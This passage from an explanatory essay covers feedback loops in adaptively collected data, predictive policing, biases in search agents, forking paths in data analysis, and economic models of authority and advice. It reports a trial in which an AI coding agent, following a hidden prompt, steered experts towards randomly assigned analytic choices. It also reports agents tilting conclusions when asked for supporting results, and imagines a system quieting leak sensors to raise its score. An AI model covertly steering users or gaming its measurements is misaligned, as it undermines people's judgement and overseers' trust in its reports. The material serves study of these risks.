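The estimates are too low because a high first result makes another inspection more likely, which tends to pull the estimate back towards 0.5, while a low first result is more likely to be the last. None of the inspections is faulty, and the three together find 1.5 leaks on average, exactly half a leak per inspection.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that an option's average is too low in expectation when the amount of data collected on it depends on its results, provided the system meets two conditions. A better average so far must never make the system less likely to pick that option, and when it doesn't pick an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Many standard algorithms for choosing what to sample meet both conditions.

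Reporting only the highest estimate produces the opposite error. In the two-district case, the higher of the two final estimates averages 0.6875, so an engineer who hears only about that district will think it is much leakier than it is.

The bias may be harmless for a utility that only wants to find leaks, because searching where the leaks seem to be is often a good way to find them. It becomes a problem when somebody reuses the records for another purpose, such as setting the repair budget for a district that the system stopped searching.

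### Predictive policing

Police departments had a related problem with software that counts incidents instead of averaging them. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, looked for drug crime using an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts.

They first needed an estimate of drug use that didn't come from the police, so they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations as elsewhere.

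Next, they ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. Finally, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted areas and those for the rest of the city then kept growing.

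Critics pointed out that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, Lum replied that drug crime was useful for the test because health surveys measure it independently. Lum also argued that the feedback loop doesn't require biased records at the start, since using the system to direct patrols would make even representative data unrepresentative.

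In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explained the loop with an urn. Red balls stand for recorded crime in one neighbourhood and black balls for recorded crime in another. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the city's only officer goes. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

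If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the urn's long-run mix still depends on the starting balls and on chance, so it need not reflect that equality. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the neighbourhood with 11%. In a simulation using figures for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, the urn eventually sent all officers to the top area, whereas patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would send 56.7% there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

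The urn model produces runaway feedback because it counts crimes without adjusting for how often officers looked for them. Dividing the count by the number of visits would stop the estimate from growing just because officers keep going back, but the smaller downward bias from the two-district case would remain.

Later evidence from real patrols is more mixed. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a Los Angeles trial that randomly assigned officers a map from either an algorithm or a human analyst each day. The racial mix of arrests didn't differ significantly between the two. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who may also have been biased. It also focused on crimes such as burglary, which are mostly reported by the public, so the feedback loop should be weaker.

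*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol to direct patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime but widened racial disparities in some kinds of arrest. Jabri also found suggestive evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents. The direction of the feedback therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, the area will look safer in the next forecast, but if they mostly discover offences that would have gone unrecorded, it will look more dangerous.

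### When acting on a forecast changes the result

Deterring the burglaries that a forecast predicted is an example of performative prediction, which Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues named in 2020. Long before that, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Three later scholars replied that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes an abrupt change in the outcome.

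*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that accurate forecasts are always possible, and efficient to find, however they influence the data. But these forecasts are often undesirable. For example, a utility could forecast that a district's pipes will fail, stop maintaining them because of the forecast, and turn out to be right. A system's record of accuracy is therefore poor evidence that acting on its forecasts helped anyone.

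### Interfering with sensors or sources

Lowering the pressure all week changes the facts by preventing some bursts, whereas interference changes only the data that the system or its principal receives. Suppose the utility's leak detectors record sound in the pipes for an hour each night, and the utility scores the system by how many detectors pick up no leak noise. The system could raise its score by recommending repairs, or by lowering the pressure for that hour so that leaks are quieter. If its objective were to reduce the water actually lost, it would have little reason to quieten the leaks this way, but the utility can only score what it measures.

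A system can also contaminate its own data when nothing rewards it for doing so. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from people's searches, and it overestimated them from 2011 to 2014. According to Lum and Isaac, many people blame another part of Google, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. A research agent could do something similar if it published its conclusions online and later retrieved them as new evidence.

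### What search agents look at

When AI agents search the web or databases, their early results also affect their later ones. Recent experiments have examined which sources these agents favour, when they stop searching, and whether they look for evidence against their first answer.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models choose products, hotels and academic papers from search results. All the models favoured some websites over others, even when the items met the same requirements and appeared at the same position. The researchers also examined pairs where the model chose only one item and one of the two met one requirement fewer. Models chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from a disfavoured one, but only 2% of the time when the sources were reversed. Relabelling an item with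 a preferred source also made models choose it more often.

Song and colleagues could make a model prefer one source by training it on examples in which the better item usually came from that source. They warn that if agents' choices feed into later training, existing preferences could grow stronger, much as in the urn.

Stopping too early is a serious problem when somebody else decides what appears first. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, had agents shop on simulated websites. The agents bought the best product for the user in 78.6% of runs on neutral sites, but in only 17.3% when the sites used sponsored placement, late fees and other common sales techniques. In a catalogue with 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first page and failed in all 50 runs. In a smaller shop, more reasoning raised the model's success rate from 51.7% to 90.0%.

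An agent can also stop searching once it finds a convenient answer. In *DRNOISE* (2026), agents had to combine scattered records to answer questions such as which supplier had both a valid safety certificate and a perfect delivery record in March. Adding one ordinary-looking document that stated a false answer lowered the accuracy of four strong models by 66 to 88 percentage points. Agents that accepted the false answer tended to search less, but some had already retrieved the records that refuted it.

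Agents can also stop searching too late. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents labelled these results useless 97–100% of the time, yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Most runs continued until the budget ran out. Adding a stopping rule to the prompt helped only partly, but software that forced an answer after five useless results raised every model's success rate when the tool was broken.

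Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether agents look for evidence against a first answer. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. This lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, mainly because its searches turned up contrary evidence much less often. Other models found and opened the contrary evidence but still gave the wrong answer. The suggestion had no detectable effect on three of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

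Past dead ends also affected whether a model changed course. An older model, Qwen3-Next, switched to a productive line of search in 87% of runs after ten irrelevant steps, but in 23.5% after ten steps down a false trail. The documents in these experiments were very short and fictional, so the exact figures may not apply to real research.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to make some choices at random. If a coin flip always decides where the third inspection goes, the expected estimate for each district is exactly 0.5. However, random inspections are usually less useful for deciding what to repair next. Suppose targeted inspections find a leak half the time and random ones a fifth of the time. A utility that reserves 100 of its 1,000 inspections for random pipes will find about 30 fewer leaks.

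Engineers also need to analyse the random inspections separately. Nie and colleagues showed that when a system chooses at random only some of the time, plain averages over all the data remain biased.

Fixing selective labels this way does more harm. To learn whether flagged pipes would burst, the utility would have to leave some of them in the ground. Based on the figures from the earlier pipe test, leaving a flagged pipe in the ground costs $22,900 more, on average, than replacing it. Releasing defendants at random would put other people at risk, and random patrols impose police attention on people nobody suspects.

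Reweighting avoids some of these drawbacks by dividing the number of findings in each place by the probability that the system would look there. Suppose 90% of patrols go to the north side of a city and 10% to the south side, and crime is equally common in both. Patrols will record nine crimes in the north for every one in the south, and dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 makes the two counts equal. Ensign and colleagues used a version of this that discards 90% of the crimes discovered in the north and 10% of those in the south. In their simulations, the urn then settled near the correct split.

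Reweighting makes estimates noisier, because one lucky find in the south counts as much as nine in the north. It also assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. And it fails if the system had no chance of looking somewhere. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is common, since cases that every expert would reject never enter the data. Language-model agents add another difficulty, because an ordinary log doesn't record how likely an agent was to make each search. Engineers could estimate this by running the agent many times from the same point, but they would have to pay for each run.

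Held-out data, which the system neither chooses nor sees, provide a more independent check. A separate crew could inspect a random sample of pipes every year with its own meters. These inspections would also expose interference with the leak detectors. But the utility has to pay for inspections that don't guide the system's daily work, and the sample goes out of date. If somebody uses the results to adjust the system, the next check needs a new sample.

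Some partial remedies for search agents are easier to apply. Hiding the names of websites weakened the preferences that Song and colleagues found, but a site's name can help an agent judge its reliability. Telling agents to look for contrary evidence had mixed results in Xiao and Yu's experiment. One model's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, but another model's fell by 10.5 points even though it opened more contrary evidence.

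### Human investigators do this too

One objection is that people have the same biases. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a hidden rule, and let them test other triples to discover it. The rule was that the numbers increase. Only six got it right the first time they announced an answer. The others had run about four tests that fitted their current guess for every one that contradicted it.

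In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 11 language models, most of them now old, and found the same tendency. Instructions that psychologists had developed for people raised the models' average success rate from 42% to 56%.

The objection also holds for policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive policing in Baltimore with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers where crime has been high. Both produced feedback loops, so going back to the older method would not have removed the problem. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was fairer on average and more accurate, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. Some versions sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

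An inspector with a bad habit affects one utility, and inspectors elsewhere may have different habits, whereas a single model can direct searches for thousands of organisations at once. Switching to another model may not help much if both make the same errors. Song and colleagues tested 12 models and found 32 websites that most of them clearly favoured or avoided. For 27 of those websites, the preference went in the same direction in all 12 models.

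Agents can also leave much better records than people do. Amani, Lee and colleagues (*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, 2026) collected 171,264 chatbot conversations from 613 volunteers, including the searches, the results and the pages cited. They also gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models and found that GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Experimenters can also rerun an agent with two search results swapped to see whether its answer changes, which they can't do with a human investigator, who would remember the first investigation.

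These records help only if somebody examines them. Lum and Isaac noted that people could expect a police chief to justify where officers went, and worried that software would shift that responsibility to a machine that seemed scientific and neutral. Even a complete log of an agent's searches shows only where it looked, so estimating what it missed requires some data that the agent didn't choose.

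## Choosing how the data are analysed

Even if the utility has solved these problems and its data are complete and representative, somebody still has to choose how to analyse the data, and that choice can determine the answer. Most datasets allow many combinations of defensible options, where a defensible option is one of several choices that competent experts could each justify.

The utility might lower the water pressure at night in two districts for a year and plan to extend the scheme if bursts fall by at least 10%.

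| | Bursts before | Bursts after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small district | 10 | 4 | −60% |
| Large district | 50 | 53 | +6% |
| Average of the two changes | | | −27% |
| All bursts added together | 60 | 57 | −5% |

The scheme passes easily if an engineer averages the two changes, but fails if the engineer adds up the bursts. Both calculations are correct. The average describes what a typical district could expect, while the total is the number of holes the crews will have to dig. Whoever chooses between them, perhaps in a single line of code, slightly changes the question and decides whether the scheme goes ahead.

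### Forking paths

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Trying many analyses and reporting only the one that passes, known as p-hacking, raises the rate of false positives far above 5%.

In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that honest researchers who run only one analysis can have the same problem, which they called the garden of forking paths. For example, an engineer might notice that a hard frost caused many of the bursts after the pressure change, and reasonably leave those weeks out. But if the frost had come before the change and made the scheme look good, the same engineer might never have thought of leaving them out. The engineer ran only one analysis, but different data would have led to a different one, so the 5% figure no longer holds.

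Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses. If their results were independent, a useless scheme would have a 56% chance of passing at least one. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above the 5% chance of passing a single analysis.

Researchers have measured the disagreement by giving many teams the same data. In a study that Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published in 2018, 29 teams examined whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, attribute such discrepancies to many reasonable decisions adding up, rather than to errors or a lack of expertise. A utility with one analyst, human or machine, would not see such disagreement because it would get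 only one answer.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Experts who use an AI agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, described in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code.

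The data described a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the decisions they faced:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
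| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison method | Adjusted levels | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Adjusting levels means comparing enrolled farms with other farms after allowing for known differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time. The first method can mislead if better farmers are more likely to enrol, and the second can mislead if the two groups were already on different trends, so an expert could defend either method.

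Without the participants' knowledge, a separate coin flip for each participant and each decision determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden prompt told the agent to argue honestly for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, where 50% would mean that the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it didn't. If they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 points more often than when it agreed.

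The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent could still affect the recommendation indirectly. The earlier choices had already shaped each participant's estimate, so a recommendation that faithfully followed the estimate would also depend on the earlier coin flips. Those four flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% deserves less weight than the 86%, because it comes from an exploratory analysis that could itself have been done in different ways.

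Participants later remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected a coin flip. Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. Participants had formal authority over every choice, but chance determined most of them.

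People's accounts of what influenced them are unreliable even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers varied the listing prices they showed to estate agents and students. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. Asking analysts how much they relied on an AI system is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

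### How far the result reaches

The researchers told the agent to take a side, so the trial shows how much influence a preference can have when an agent argues for it. An ordinary agent might argue less. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. Participants knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. An engineer who has worked with pipes for twenty years might resist the agent more.

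However, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect. Education and trust in AI made no reliable difference either. But with 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between experienced and inexperienced analysts.

Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering in advance stops researchers from choosing an analysis to suit the results, and registering late gives less protection against this. This could matter for the borderline 17-point effect, but it is very unlikely to account for a 72-point one.

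Agents also have preferences that nobody assigned. In a separate check, an agent without the hidden instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations, so an agent choosing at random would pick any given combination about 3% of the time. If many cooperatives used this agent and accepted its choices, their studies would tend to agree, and readers might mistake that for independent confirmation. In a post about its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic warns that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society. The 91% figure doesn't measure how strongly an ordinary agent steers people towards its preferred options, or how often people accept them.

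Using the agent also appeared to have large benefits. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses by people working without AI had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. But all 50 participants in the trial had an agent, and the coin flips determined only what it favoured. The report mentions no random assignment for the analysts without AI, so they may have differed in skill or motivation. The comparison is therefore only suggestive, though the groups would have to be very different to explain the whole gap in serious flaws.

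If the benefit is even partly real, a cooperative that bans the agent would avoid an arbitrary choice between sound analyses but run a much greater risk of an unsound one. It would do better to keep using the agent for coding and choose the method itself. Checking the agent's work for errors doesn't give the cooperative that choice, because, as KIberblick points out, the decisions contain no errors for a reviewer to find.

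### Persuasion, low effort or deference

At least three things could explain why participants followed the agent so often. The agent may have persuaded them with good arguments. They may have put little effort into choices that seemed not to matter. Or they may have deferred, accepting an option because the agent recommended it.

The trial offers some support for each explanation. Participants repeated the agent's arguments, which suggests persuasion, but people who had deferred and then had to give reasons would probably repeat them too. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, which looks like low effort or deference. Low effort can be sensible when both options are defensible, and little was at stake because the farms were fictional. But low effort explains the frequent switching less well, because participants who had already taken a side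 could have kept to it, although arguing with an agent takes some effort.

The order of the conversation also matters. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The first figure or proposal people hear tends to pull their later judgements towards it. Anchoring could contribute under any of the three explanations.

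New versions of the trial could separate them. In its pure form, each explanation predicts that a different change would reduce the agent's influence:

| Change to the trial | If persuasion | If low effort | If deference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent states a preference but gives no reasons | Influence falls | No change | No change |
| Participants see that the choice could reverse their recommendation | No change | Influence falls | No change |
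| The same arguments appear under a student's name | No change | No change | Influence falls |

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on the second change. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked difficult questions, chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong, and could always decline to answer. People with access to AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made participants seek and follow the advice less, so low effort explains part of the effect. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. The questions had right and wrong answers, so experts choosing between two defensible methods might respond differently.

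The best remedy depends on the explanation. If analysts are putting in little effort, showing them which choices affect the recommendation should help. If they are deferring to the agent, hiding its preference until they have chosen would help more. Analysts persuaded by good arguments are in a better position, but they still need to hear the arguments for the other option.

### When agents analyse data alone

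Agents can also run a whole analysis with nobody reviewing their choices. This raises the further concerns that they will search for significant results and that their conclusions will depend on the wording of the prompt.

Bertran and colleagues tested both with 4,946 runs of four language models that are now old. The models analysed the football data, a trial of whether AI tools slowed programmers down, and survey data on television news and political views. The researchers fixed the quantity that each run had to estimate, so differences in the results couldn't come merely from measuring different things. Even so, independent runs on the same data often produced opposite conclusions.

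They also varied the prompt. Some prompts were neutral, and others described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Two more asked the model to look for supporting results, and the stronger of these openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strongest request for support than with the most sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming one. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Users may therefore do little harm by mentioning a hunch, but they may well get a better result if they keep asking for one.

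A second AI system audited every run and rejected 34% of them, including 57% of the runs with the strongest prompt and 23% of those with the neutral one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it, because an agent can reach the desired conclusion using only steps that an auditor would accept.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness in newer agents. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent ran the task 20 times. Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, while a sample of the human teams averaged 16. Despite the variety of methods, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

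When the prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration researcher's views, they changed their methods, but their overall estimates and conclusions stayed the same. The agents did better here than human researchers with such views, who had shifted their estimates. But telling Claude Code to look for supporting results raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed.

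The bias came in at the last step, where an analyst turns many estimates into one conclusion. A strict analyst might decide beforehand that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Claude Code left out such a rule rather than loosening it. The estimates themselves were correct, so a checker would have had to compare them with the written conclusion to notice the problem. People also draw conclusions that don't match their own results. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their stated conclusions.

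Agents can also disagree when nobody is pushing them. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one analytical task and found that some left out files or interpreted years differently. In *150 claude agents same data different results*, researchers had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on the same ten years of stock-market data. They found that the agents still disagreed, though the structure of their disagreement differed from that among people.

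This variety seems to conflict with the finding that one agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The tasks were different, which may fully explain the discrepancy. But an agent could also try 50 models in every run and still usually choose the same one. An agent that makes consistent choices may bias every user's results in the same way. If its choices vary, a user can rerun the analysis until it gives the result they want.

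### What scientists want to keep

In November 2026 the research institute Ai2 published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists about how they would want to use agents. Many were glad to hand over processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and routine administration. They wanted to be able to check which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for and which files it had opened. One early-career biologist deliberately limited AI use while learning skills to teach to future students. Ai2 concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how to evaluate them.

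The interviewees came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so they may not be typical. Their preferred division of labour is also a problem because processing data and writing code sound routine but involve many of the choices about the analysis. When Alizadeh and colleagues had agents reproduce a published study without its code, the agents had to guess how to treat an income of 999,996, which was a code for "no answer". The original paper didn't explain this or three similar choices, and different guesses changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. A scientist who decides the method and delegates the coding also delegates such choices, probably without knowing that they exist.

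### Remedies

Analysts could write down their own view before asking the agent. This takes a minute or two and removes the agent's advantage of speaking first. The protection seems limited, since participants in the trial who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. That is lower than the overall rate of 86%, but the researchers didn't randomly choose who took a side first, and people with firm opinions may be harder to persuade. If the analyst does switch, the note is still evidence that the agent changed their mind.

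The researchers who ran the trial also suggest that agents present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They trace the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", so hearing the other case should help if users are being persuaded, but it will help less if they are skimming. It also doesn't help with choices that the agent never presents as choices. The researchers had identified the trial's four choices in advance, whereas an ordinary analysis has dozens, and the agent decides which of them to mention. Turner recommends adding standing instructions to a file that coding agents read, telling them to state their choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This is easy to try, but it still relies on the agent to recognise when it is making a choice.

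Registering the analysis in advance addresses Gelman and Loken's problem, because the choices can no longer depend on the results, but it doesn't remove the influence of the agent's preferences. In the trial, the coin flips came before anyone had seen a result, so a participant who had drafted a plan with the agent's help would probably have registered the choices the agent preferred. The analyst therefore needs to make the main choices before consulting the agent.

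An agent also has to be held to its plan. In the immigration study, Claude Code estimated more models than it had planned in every run, 2.6 times as many on average. The human teams estimated 1.8 times as many as they had planned. Extra analyses can be useful checks, but they also provide more results to choose from. Claude Code's conclusions changed when it dropped the decision rule, so it would be safer to register that rule as well and have a short, fixed program apply it to the estimates.

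Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose the prompts behind an AI analysis, just as they share code and data. This would expose a user who had asked for a significant result. It wouldn't have exposed the coin flips, because the participants never saw the hidden prompt. To expose hidden prompts, the company or employer that configures the agent would have to disclose the instructions it gave, and even those wouldn't reveal preferences that a model acquired in training.

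The most thorough remedy is to run all the defensible analyses and report all the results, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. This used to take a lot of work, but an agent can quickly run all 16 combinations of four two-way choices. If they all favour the scheme, it doesn't matter which one the agent preferred. If the results differ, the analyst can find out which choice changes them and concentrate on that one. This would address low effort particularly well, since it shows people which choices matter.

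Somebody still has to decide which analyses are defensible, and an agent that lists them keeps much of the influence it had when it chose one. Adding twenty minor variations of a favourable analysis would make the favourable answer look dominant. So "80% of analyses support the scheme" does not mean the scheme has an 80% chance of working. Small choices, such as how to code missing income, could also produce more combinations than anyone can review. A sensible compromise is for people who know the subject to list the main choices, and for several independent agent runs to search for ones they missed.

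Running every analysis also doesn't remove the need to decide what the answer is for. The utility could report both the 27% fall and the 5% fall, but averaging them into a 16% fall would describe neither the typical district nor the total number of bursts. An agent can show the managers that their decision depends on which figure they use. The managers still have to decide whether they care more about the typical district or the total, because that can't be determined from the data.

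## Approving a decision and actually making it

A manager who reads the analysis and signs the list of pipes has approved a decision, but may have played little part in making it. In that case, the manager has formal authority (the right to decide) but little real authority (control over the outcome). *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone can have the first without the second even when nobody breaks a rule. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

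### Why the informed party ends up deciding

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal asks an agent to look into several projects, of which at most one will go ahead. The projects look identical at first, and some are bad enough that nobody would want to pick blindly. Each party chooses how much effort to put into finding out what the projects are worth. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e.

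The principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal. The agent's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. A principal who knows the projects picks the best one, whatever the agent proposes. A principal who doesn't know them accepts the agent's proposal, because αB is better than nothing and any other choice might be much worse. Before subtracting the cost of effort, the principal can expect:

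E · B + (1 − E) · e · αB

Suppose the utility's manager has the right to overrule the AI system in every case but learns enough to judge the plans in only 20% of them. The system learns enough in 90%, and α is 0.6. The manager then chooses the plan in 20% of cases and the system chooses it in 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough to act.

If the manager gave up the right to overrule, and both parties put in the same effort as before, the expected benefit would still fall by E · e · (1 − α) · B, which here is 7.2% of B. The right matters only when both parties know the projects and prefer different ones, so it is worth nothing to a manager who never learns anything independently.

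A better system also gives the manager less reason to check it. The manager's gain from becoming informed is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.6, this falls from 0.70B to 0.46B as e, the system's chance of being informed, rises from 50% to 90%. If α then rises to 0.9, the gain falls to 0.19B. So a manager who stops reading the files may be responding sensibly to a good system. The danger is that the manager still won't read them after an update makes the system worse.

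Human subordinates, however, gain less from investigating the more often their boss learns enough to overrule them, so giving them more control encourages initiative. An AI system is unlikely to search less thoroughly because a manager overruled it last month. If the agent's effort is fixed, the principal in this model never gains by giving up formal authority. A utility might still give up that authority to save time, but it doesn't need to do so to motivate the system.

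An organisation may need to motivate its engineers, though. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a principal who can give a decision to either a person or an AI. Few people will study a case carefully if they expect the machine to decide it. If the principal wants the person to keep studying the options, it may therefore make sense to give that person the authority, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased.

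Aghion and Tirole note that even an uninformed principal can refuse to approve a decision until the agent supplies checkable evidence against the worst possibilities. For example, a manager who can't tell which plan is best could still demand readings showing that the proposed plan doesn't neglect the hospital's water main.

The principal could also let the agent act first and step in later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. This leaves some mistakes uncorrected. If stopping a crew after it has dug the trench costs $8,000, the manager will accept any mistake that costs less than that.

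### Advice from someone who wants something else

So far, the agent has had no chance to lie. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed advice that the listener can't verify, given by an adviser whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. Suppose that between 0 and 100 pipes in a large district need replacing, with every number equally likely, and only the adviser knows how many. The adviser always wants to replace 10 more than necessary.

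If the manager believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each one. The manager would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would add 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing. The manager can rely on a vaguer report, in which the adviser says only whether the number is below or above 30. The manager then replaces 15 pipes or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An adviser who knows that the number is exactly 30 wants to replace 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The adviser prefers 15 when the number is below 30 and 65 when it is above, and so has no reason to lie.

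With this advice, the manager misses the right number by 14.5 pipes on average, compared with 10 if the adviser decides and 25 if the manager ignores the adviser and replaces 50. The manager does best by handing over the decision, even though the adviser will predictably replace too many pipes.

If the adviser wanted 30 extra pipes instead of 10, no report would be believable. Delegating would then mean an error of 30, and the manager would do better to ignore the adviser and replace 50. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that, in general, delegation beats asking for advice when the difference in interests is small compared with what the principal doesn't know. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a paper on AI advice to organisations, treats this condition as one of the standard limits on delegation.

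The condition is hard to apply to an AI system because the manager has to know roughly how biased the system is. An adviser who wants 10 extra pipes should make the decision and one who wants 30 extra should have no say, but their reports might be equally convincing. Spot checks help because they show how large the bias is and make lying riskier.

### Honest evidence that the adviser selected

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011 that even an adviser who never lies can control the outcome by choosing what evidence to produce. In the example of the pipe with a 20% chance of failing, replacement costs $30,000 and a burst costs $100,000, so the manager replaces a pipe when its chance of failing is at least 30%. The adviser wants as many replacements as possible and can choose the test, but must report the result honestly.

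The adviser's best choice is a test that flags every failing pipe and 58.3% of sound ones. Out of 100 pipes, it flags all 20 failing ones and about 47 of the 80 sound ones, so a flagged pipe has a 30% chance of failing, which is just high enough for the manager to replace it.

| | No test | The test from the earlier example | The adviser's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a flagged pipe is failing | – | 53% | 30% |
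| Pipes replaced, out of 100 | 0 | 34 | 67 |
| Bursts, out of 100 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected cost per pipe | $20,000 | $12,200 | $20,000 |

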